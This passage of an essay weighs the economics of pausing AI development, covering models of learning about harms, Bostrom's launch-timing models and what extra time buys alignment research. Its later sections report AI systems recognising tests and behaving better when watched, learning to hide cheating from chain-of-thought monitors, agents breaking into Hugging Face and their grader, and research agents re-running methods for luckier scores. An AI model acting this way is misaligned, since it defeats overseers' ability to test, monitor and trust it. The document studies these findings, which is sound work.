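Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early, because each firm bears only part of the damage it risks. But their most important assumption for the pace of AI is that whether and when the disaster happens does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so the planner learns as much in a year when nobody uses it as in a year when everyone does. They make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about harms, which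 could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), reversed this assumption. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely people use a technology in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that the regulator discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of people using the technology, so the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding out if 30 percent use it and learns nothing if nobody does.

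Suppose first that she can withdraw the technology after the first period. Without learning, she should adopt it only if the chance of harm, μ, is below b/d. With learning by doing, she should adopt it everywhere at once as long as μ is below

(1 + v) × b / (d + v × b)

where v is what a benefit one period later is worth today. This limit is always the higher of the two. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its own proof give a plus.) She accepts an expected loss in the first period in exchange for knowing what to do in the second.

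In the earlier two-period example, let b be 100 and d be 500, so that a safe technology is worth 100 a period and a harmful one −400, and let v be 0.95. Adoption then makes sense if the chance of harm is below 20 percent without learning, or below about 33 percent with learning by doing. At 25 percent, adopting everywhere loses 25 on average in the first period, but there is a 75 percent chance that the technology proves safe and brings another 100 in the second, which is worth 0.95 × 0.75 × 100 = 71.25 today. The total is 46.25, compared with 0 for never adopting.

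Gans calls the other kind of learning "lab learning", since it takes place without any use in the market. The same technology, with its 25 percent chance of harm, then looks quite different:

| How the regulator learns | If she can withdraw it later | If she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | never adopt: 0 | never adopt: 0 |
| Only from use | adopt everywhere now: 46 | never adopt: 0 |
| A laboratory test that catches half of harmful technologies | wait, adopt if it passes: 24 | wait, adopt if it passes: 24 |
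| A perfect laboratory test | wait, adopt if it passes: 71 | wait, adopt if it passes: 71 |

If she can withdraw the technology, the test must catch at least 74 percent of harmful technologies for waiting to be better than learning from use. Much of the difference between the two models comes from how good they assume such tests are.

Irreversibility favours caution whether a planner learns by waiting or by use. If she can learn only from use and can't withdraw the technology, the range of chances of harm at which she should adopt it purely to learn shrinks from 20–33 percent to about 20–23 percent. She should also be more careful with technologies she expects to be worthwhile. At a 15 percent chance of harm, she would adopt everywhere if she could never learn. If she can learn only from use, the best policy is to let about 72 percent of people use the technology. If she has a laboratory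 test that catches more than about 44 percent of harmful technologies, she should delay adoption entirely.

The table's two columns treat reversibility as a fixed property of the technology, although it depends on how far the technology has spread. A school that has tried AI tutors for a term can drop them, but a country that has rewritten its exams and stopped hiring teachers will find that much harder. Adopting quickly to learn can therefore remove the option to act on the lesson. Gans makes a similar point about research, where companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few designs, and by the time a harm emerges it may be too late to switch. He mentions nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors at the expense of safer or more efficient ones.

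The widest use is not always the most informative. In Gans's model, complete adoption is certain to reveal any harm. In practice, if every school in a country adopts the same tool in the same year, nobody can tell whether a fall in test scores comes from the tool or from something else. Medical trials keep a comparison group for this reason. Staggering a rollout across regions would probably reveal more than releasing the technology everywhere at once, even if it takes longer.

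### Releasing to a few people first

A regulator can also let a small number of people use the technology and see what happens. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how large such a trial should be. A developer first releases an algorithm to a limited group and then, with the results in hand, either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. Let x be the size of the trial as a fraction of the number of users needed for a certain answer. The chance that the trial gives an answer is

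x^a

where a is between 0 and 1. If a is close to 1, the chance rises in proportion to use, as in Gans's model. If a is close to 0, a handful of users is enough, which is nearly the same as a laboratory test. The exponent therefore determines which of the earlier models is the better guide. When a is 0.25, a trial with 1 percent of the necessary users has a 32 percent chance of giving an answer.

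Suppose the damage in the running example is 2,000 instead of 500, and the chance of harm is still 25 percent. Full adoption now loses 400 on average in the first period, far more than the 71 the knowledge is worth, so under Gans's assumptions the technology never comes into use. But if a is 0.25 and only a release to everyone would settle for certain whether the technology is harmful, the regulator does best with a trial on about 1.6 percent of users. The trial has a 35 percent chance of giving an answer and is worth about 19 after subtracting the expected harm to the participants.

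The right value of *a* surely varies from harm to harm. A small trial will quickly reveal a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, but it may not reveal an effect on national elections at all.

Guerreiro and colleagues expect developers to run larger trials than society would choose, because developers bear little of the harm and tend to be optimistic about it. Taxing the harm after the fact doesn't fully solve this, since an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. They propose that the regulator set the size of the trial and then decide, based on its results, whether the developer may release the product. They report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would deliberately restrict a release to learn about risks. They now point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model that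 began in April 2026. A company may also restrict a release to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, so learning may not have been the only motive.

They treat an irreversible release as a case in which the second period counts for nothing. Trials then have no value, and the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This assumption is stronger than irreversibility requires, because even if the people in a trial could never stop using the product, the regulator could still protect everyone outside the trial.

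### Misuse, economic harm and loss of control

Gans's case is strongest for economic harm. A laboratory can test whether a model writes good legal contracts, but not what happens to young lawyers when every firm uses one, because that depends on how firms, clients and universities respond to each other. Gans makes the same argument about education, where AI may weaken the incentive to study but also provide personal tutoring, and a short experiment could be misleading about the net effect. Some people have to use the technology before anyone can measure such effects. These harms also tend to build up slowly and leave time for correction, although the example of schools shows that correction isn't guaranteed.

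His regulator always reacts as soon as she learns of a harm, but real governments can take years to agree that a harm exists and years more to pass a law. Learning by doing is worth much less to a government that can't act on what it learns. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable to start building the capacity to act, the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.

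Developers can learn about misuse partly by waiting and partly by use. Before release, they hire experts to try to make a model help with fraud, hacking or weapons. This practice, known as red-teaming, can reveal dangerous abilities, but developers learn much less from it about how many criminals will use those abilities or how quickly banks and software companies will strengthen their defences. For fraud, they can learn these things after release with tolerable harm, because each incident is limited and they can close accounts. This doesn't hold if they have published the model's weights (its numerical settings), since anyone can keep a copy. A single biological attack might kill a great many people, so for biological weapons, testing before release is the only acceptable source of evidence, even though it is imperfect.

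Loss of control is the hardest case for learning by doing. In Gans's reversible case, finding out that a technology is harmful means suffering one period of damage. Suppose instead that the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe that ends everything, with a loss of D. In the example with a 25 percent chance of harm, using the technology is worth 75 on average in the first period and 71.25 in the second, minus 0.25 × D. The total is negative if D is above 585, or about six periods of the technology's benefits. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1 percent would still use the technology unless D were above about 19,300. People learn from using it only if they survive, and then they learn only that the catastrophe has not happened so far.

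Years of use without a warning are weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction. Both models assume that harmful technologies reveal themselves at a known rate. If Acemoglu and Lensman's planner expects a harmful technology to produce a warning with 5 percent probability each year, twenty years without one lower her estimated probability of disaster from 20 to 8 percent. If the true chance of a warning in those years was zero, her estimate should still be 20 percent.

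People who favour continued development reasonably reply that large failures usually follow smaller ones. Systems too weak to take over may still deceive their operators or escape a test environment, and developers can study how they did it. Developers learned in this way from the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The value of such episodes depends on whether stronger systems will fail in the same ways as weaker ones, or in new ways after developers have trained away the failures they could see.

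*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's short account of Gans's argument, bases the case for a pause on learning about harms during it. Without such learning, the account holds, there is no option but to push forward "unless you are really worried". That exception covers most people who call for a pause. The same account applies Acemoglu and Lensman's logic "at least" to non-existential risks. Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's settles what to do about extinction.

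### Training a stronger system

All of these models concern adoption, the decision to use a technology that already exists. Gans introduces the 2023 open letter as a call for a pause on AI adoption. But the letter concerned the *training* of stronger systems, and people could have kept using GPT-4 throughout. His argument therefore doesn't apply directly to the pause it proposed. A training pause gives people more time to learn by doing with existing systems and only postpones what they would learn from stronger ones.

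Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development, so that people can discover harms while it is still possible to limit them. But a company can't train a stronger model for only 1 percent of the population. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner protects the most dangerous sectors by leaving them until last. She can do this when a developer releases a model, but not when it trains one, because the trained model can be used for any purpose. At the training stage, the closest equivalent to a small trial is a small increase in capability, followed by enough time to study the result, much as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits.

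A developer can also train a system without letting the public use it, whereas Gans's model combines the two steps. This makes training a low-risk way to learn about economic harm, because an unreleased model displaces no workers and its developer can measure what it does before deciding whether to release it. But if the concern is loss of control, training itself may be dangerous, since a sufficiently capable system could cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Withholding the release would not prevent that harm. Thieves could also steal the model, and deleting the developer's copy would not erase what its staff and competitors have learned about how to build another.

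Finally, evidence of safety accumulates differently for frontier AI than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. There, whether the technology will cause a disaster is fixed from the start, so every year without one makes it look safer, even as its quality improves. With frontier AI, each new generation could bring a new danger. If every generation had an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden danger, ten years of safe experience with the current model would provide no evidence about its successor. If the danger instead depended on something all generations share, such as the training method, the same experience would be some evidence that the next one was safe too. Researchers can use existing models to investigate which case is closer to the truth.

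## What extra time would buy for alignment research

Researchers can use extra months before a launch to make a system safer or to measure how safe it already is. Safety improvements help even if the company has already fixed the launch date and ignores every test. Only test results have value of information, and only if the launch decision depends on them, as in the two-period example.

Bostrom (2026) separates these benefits in one of the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Most of the paper works out how long a decision-maker who already knows the risk should wait, counting only the interests of people alive today. In the part on testing, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk.

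### A launch that depends on test results

The model begins when developers first have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they could launch. Bostrom deliberately leaves the term loose, but it roughly means AI as capable as people in general. The true chance that launching it immediately would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The decision-maker gives each value equal weight, so her average estimate is 50 percent. Bostrom chose a wide range to cover the extremes, not as a forecast.

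Safety work lowers the risk during a delay. Bostrom assumes that progress is fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and that it slows as they use up the easy gains. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

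She runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. If the risk is *r*, the system fails the test with probability *r* and otherwise passes. After a pass, she multiplies the weight on each of the seven possible risk levels by 1 − *r* for that level, then rescales the weights to add up to one. After a fail, she multiplies by *r* instead.

On this schedule the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. The system has a 60 percent chance of passing. A pass lowers her estimate to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent. The probability-weighted average of the two is still 40 percent, because the test itself does not reduce the risk.

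About every 18 days, the decision-maker chooses whether to launch or keep waiting. This is a partially observed Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which she never sees the true state and has to act on her beliefs about it. Bostrom solved it numerically by working backwards from a distant end date, which gave a policy that assigns "launch" or "wait" to every combination of date and belief. With a fixed launch date, she would wait equally long for a good system and a terrible one. Under the policy, she waits on average 1.4 years if the risk started at 1 percent, 4.9 years if it started at 50 percent and 8.9 years if it started at 99 percent, although she never learns the true starting risk.

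### Why the tests gained so little

To measure what the tests were worth, Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed pause for someone who is just as uncertain but has no tests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for eight scenarios, which differ in how soon the AGI arrives and how quickly safety work lowers the risk. Four of them appear below, with waits counted from the day the AGI exists.

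| When the AGI exists | Safety progress outside the fast early phase | Average wait, without and with tests | Average risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 percent a year | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9 and 20.6 percent | 3.58 percent |
| Now | 10 percent a year | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4 and 16.9 percent | 2.95 percent |
| In 5 years | 10 percent a year | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1 and 11.5 percent | 1.71 percent |
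| In 20 years | 10 percent a year | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2 and 4.2 percent | 0.06 percent |

Testing doesn't always lengthen the wait. In the second scenario it shortens the average wait by two years, and the decision-maker accepts slightly more risk at launch in return. In the last scenario, twenty years of earlier safety work have left so little risk that she would launch within a few months whatever the tests showed.

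Bostrom attributes the small gains mainly to how rare and insensitive he made the tests. In the first scenario, the second test comes after about seven months, the third after twenty, and the fourth only after six years. A system with a 10 percent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 51 percent of the time. He adds that real tests could show researchers where to direct their safety work, a benefit the model leaves out.

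I think the decision-maker's appetite for risk matters at least as much. She cares only about people now alive, who would gain centuries of healthy life from a success. Bostrom's simpler model, which ignores risk aversion, implies that she should launch at any risk below about 53 percent once safety progress has slowed to 2 percent a year. Few test results would stop her. If she instead refuses to launch above 10 percent, then in the first scenario, without tests, she would have to wait about 41 years for safety work to bring the average risk down that far. With the same weak tests, she has a 43 percent chance of seeing three passes in a row, which would lower her estimate to 8.5 percent after only 20 months.

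All of this again assumes that she acts on the results, a condition that Bostrom calls crucial.

### Systems that recognise a test

The tests in this model are weak, but the chance of failing them depends only on the true risk. That would no longer hold if an AI system behaved better when it recognised a test. Suppose half of the systems that would have failed each test notice it and behave well. Three passes in a row would then leave a risk of about 17 percent instead of 8.5 percent, and a decision-maker who didn't know about the problem would launch at twice the risk she expected.

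Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models' ability to recognise tests matters because they can behave differently when they believe they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that training OpenAI's o3 model to stop breaking rules covertly reduced its rate of covert actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being evaluated, so the researchers could not rule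 out that better recognition of tests explained part of the drop. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts writes for governments, described it as increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A second source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that a monitor reading this reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints placed in test questions in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them.

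These findings weaken the case for waiting to learn, since passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system can fake it, however long one waits for the result. They also give a reason to pause development while learning. If a developer trains a stronger model every few months, the people who write tests have to keep adapting to new models. During a pause, they could spend a year finding out how one model recognises tests and building tests it can't recognise. They might not succeed, and the developer could undermine the work by training the model to pass the new tests as soon as they existed.

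### What Amodei would do with a year or two

Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that extra time has recently become much more useful. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with it. He compared studying the alignment of models at that time to doing psychology experiments on bacteria, because they could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

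The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the four uses the essay proposes for the time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Operational excellence and alignment would mostly make systems safer, while interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing would mostly show how safe they are, although a researcher who finds the cause of a fault can often fix it too. Interpretability could matter especially if models recognise tests, because a model's internal workings may be harder to disguise than its behaviour. Amodei also wants to use the time for public debate about how society uses the technology.

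He doesn't want training to stop. His plan relies on outside evaluators inside the companies and on agreements among companies and governments to limit the pace. He gives no figure for how much the risk would fall, and he doesn't explain why a year or two would be enough when six months in 2023 would have been useless.

Part of his argument is easy to accept. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that was grading them. Researchers can now study that behaviour directly, whereas in 2023 they could mostly only speculate about it. His comparison with bacteria is less persuasive, because a critic could apply it to 2026 as well. If lessons from weak models don't carry over to much stronger ones, lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligent one.

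### Automated alignment researchers

The best evidence on how fast researchers can make AI models safer comes from an experiment in which AI replaced most of the researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (flattery), power seeking, leaking private information and cheating on a task's scoring. All ten already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions.

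For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model on one chip for about half an hour. These models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings before trying again. To score well, a method had to improve the model on every benchmark for that failure without clearly damaging its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues withheld one further benchmark from the agents to check that the improvement was general.

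The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical safety work, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, and the people closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150. Starting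 the agents from a human idea did not change how well they did.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. The people submitted their ideas once, with no chance to see results and improve them, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates the winner's quality. A fair contest would have given the people the same feedback, and its outcome is unknown.

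The winning methods also lowered the models' instruction-following scores on all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. These drops still counted as "without clearly damaging" the models because the check used only 200 questions, so it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further trial, the agents worked on a much stronger system, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on it and raised its score on a simulated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model better at recognising evaluations, because a model could otherwise raise its score by spotting the audit.

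Other teams have reported similar results on narrower problems. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced flattery and political bias with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on a harder problem, how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. They looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents.

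If results like these hold up, extra months would do little for failures that people can already measure, because a few agents can make large improvements in days. The time would matter more for failures without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, so agents have nothing to improve against. Other failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes faster.

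The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor that read their written reasoning flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery". None of these attempts became a reported result, and the agents wrote down what they were doing, which suggests that chains of thought were still useful evidence in 2026. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. On research that people find hard to check, an agent that did try hard could produce a year of apparent safety progress that was worthless.

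### Will work on today's models carry over?

Bostrom shares some of Amodei's doubts about early safety work. He argues that until AGI exists, researchers don't know which algorithms it will use and can't test their methods on it, so he assumes only moderate progress before then. A gain that survives on a model 4.7 times larger is encouraging, but that increase in size is a small step compared with the change from systems that people can easily correct to systems that might resist correction. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training of the same model on other tasks.

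Yet their experiment also contains evidence that older research stays useful. When the agents tackled flattery, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach published in 2023. Against power seeking, 95 percent used a family of training methods whose most common version also dates from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single trial, the agents closed about 21 percent of the gap on flattery instead of 29 percent. Much of what alignment researchers learned in 2023, the year Amodei considers too early, was still in use three years later, at least for the ordinary failures of small models. Nobody yet knows whether it will help against a system that is trying to deceive its operators.

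### A pause can cut safety work too

Safety research uses the same chips as everything else, so its progress during a pause depends on how the pause allocates them. Li Gan compares several versions of a pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his scenario, a company normally spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research, and the rest on serving customers. One proposal would give all the computing power to customers, leaving none for safety research. Another would move the freed half to safety research, raising its share from 5 percent to 55 percent. Both would pause capability work, but they would have very different effects on what researchers learned.

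Safety researchers also depend on capability work for their tools. The agents in the August experiment ran on one of Anthropic's strongest models, and a long pause would keep later agents at the same level. This argument is stronger against a very long pause than against a short one, because researchers have only begun to use the agents they already have.

AI companies fund much alignment research from the business that a pause would slow. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could provoke the leading companies into playing down the risks, pushing safety researchers aside and cutting their resources. He also warns that paperwork could displace real safety work. But he allows that even a failed campaign could raise spending on safety, since governments and companies might offer the money as an easier concession than a pause.

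### Nobody knows what a month is worth

Amodei's argument and nearly every model of pausing need a figure for how much risk a month of safety research removes, but Gan points out that nobody has measured it. For his own scenario, he estimated from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the hazard halves every 2.9 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety research. Two years at that rate would cut a 20 percent risk to below 0.1 percent. In Bostrom's slower scenario, two years of work on a finished system would cut the same risk only to about 10 percent.

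The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Gan assumes that safety research gets every chip, which no company would allow for long, and Bostrom doesn't say how many chips his researchers have. Still, the risk remaining after two years differs more than a hundredfold between them. McAleese's earlier guess, that a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent, is more pessimistic than either. All three figures are assumptions, and a reader can get almost any answer about the right length of a pause by choosing among them.

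Forecasters can say more about how much time a rule would provide than about what researchers would achieve with it. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that barring companies from using each new model in AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. He gives no comparable estimate of what researchers would achieve in those two months.

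Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but he still rejected a pause. Lifland replied the next day that reaching a very small risk would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but objected that Amodei asserts that the risk is manageable without arguing for it.

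The August experiment is the closest thing to a measurement so far, but it can't settle this disagreement. Its scores measure how much of the gap on a benchmark a method closed, and nobody knows how to convert that into a probability of catastrophe. Closing 85 percent of the gap on deception might remove most of the danger from deceptive systems, or almost none if the remaining lies are the ones a system tells when it has the most to gain.

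## What delay costs

Every month that researchers spend making a system safer postpones whatever good it would do. How much that matters depends largely on whose lives count. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might find treatments for much of what kills them. Someone who counts only people alive today will therefore see delay as a serious loss, while someone who also counts future generations will see it as a small one, because those generations lose little if a good future starts ten years late and lose everything if it never starts.

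Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a *person-affecting* view throughout, which counts only existing people, rather than an *impersonal* view, which counts everyone who might ever live. It compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. Bostrom thinks the more common comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes.

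### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years of life, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

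(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition is then

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

Bostrom told one reader that he doesn't mean a 97 percent risk is acceptable, although his paper labels these thresholds "acceptable AI-risk". The figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. He says it leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, as well as risk aversion and the differences between old and young. His later models add the option of waiting and risk aversion, but none of the models counts people who are not yet born.

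Another reader pointed out an odd consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that definition, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would agree to that exchange, and anyone who wants humanity to continue should think the gamble worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. That is a good reason to reject the exchange, but it doesn't make the gamble better.

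The threshold also depends on the medical gains. If people could expect to live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, Bostrom's threshold would be 33 percent. He considers 1,400 conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But in the models, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but somebody would still have to manufacture the treatments and pay for them, and several people who replied to him doubted that everyone would receive them.

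Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting for it less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a gap in a paper that models safety progress in such detail. That likelihood also matters for a pause in training stronger models, because researchers could keep using existing and specialised systems to develop drugs.

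### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the decision-maker choose the launch date. Let p₀ be the risk if the launch happened today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work lowers it. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years. The first part is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

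(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is nearly Binder's rule for a single leap, except that the background hazard is now an individual's 2.5 percent annual chance of dying instead of the chance that civilisation ends. The waits below come from Bostrom, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if risk starts at 50 percent | Wait if risk starts at 80 percent |
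|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | none | none | none |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99 percent | 0.5 percent | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. During a year's wait, 2.5 percent of people die, and each of them loses a 50 percent chance of a very long life. That loss is equivalent to about 1.25 percentage points of risk. If safety work lowers the risk by 1 percent of its current level each year, the first year removes only half a point, so it is better to launch immediately. If safety work lowers it by 10 percent a year, the first year removes five points, and waiting is worthwhile until the yearly reduction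 shrinks to match the loss. If it lowers the risk by 99 percent a year, the first year removes nearly all of the risk, so a one-year wait is enough.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The actual rate is lower because most people are decades away from the ages at which death rates climb steeply. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the people alive. Over ten years, about 7 percent of today's population would die at that rate, compared with 22 percent in the model. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be a little lower, since today's population will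 age during the wait.

The right launch date also differs from person to person. If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, someone with a constant death rate and ten years left on average should want an immediate launch at any risk below 48 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 13 percent. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

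One ethical view holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. This view would slow the timetable considerably, because most of the 1,400 years would be worth almost nothing and the young would have the most to lose from a launch that went wrong. Bostrom rejects it and thinks people undervalue long lives mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

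### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The first is a 3 percent yearly discount on future years of life. The second is that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. The third is risk aversion. Their effects on the best wait differ a great deal:

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Every year counts equally | With 3 percent discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
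|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, falling 10 percent a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50 percent, falling 10 percent a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 percent, falling 1 percent a year | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 80 percent, falling 1 percent a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting has the largest effect. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching immediately rather than never from 97 percent to 44 percent. Whether people should discount their own later years this way is disputed. Bostrom counts the chance of dying separately, so the 3 percent reflects only caring less about what happens later.

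The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting. An impatient person who expects only more years of the same quality has little reason to hurry, because the extra years come at the end of her life. If she expects a much better life to begin at launch, impatience makes her want to launch sooner. But if the risk is high enough, no improvement in quality justifies an immediate launch. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, anyone facing a risk above 34 percent should wait, even for an infinitely good life, because waiting improves her chance of living to enjoy it.

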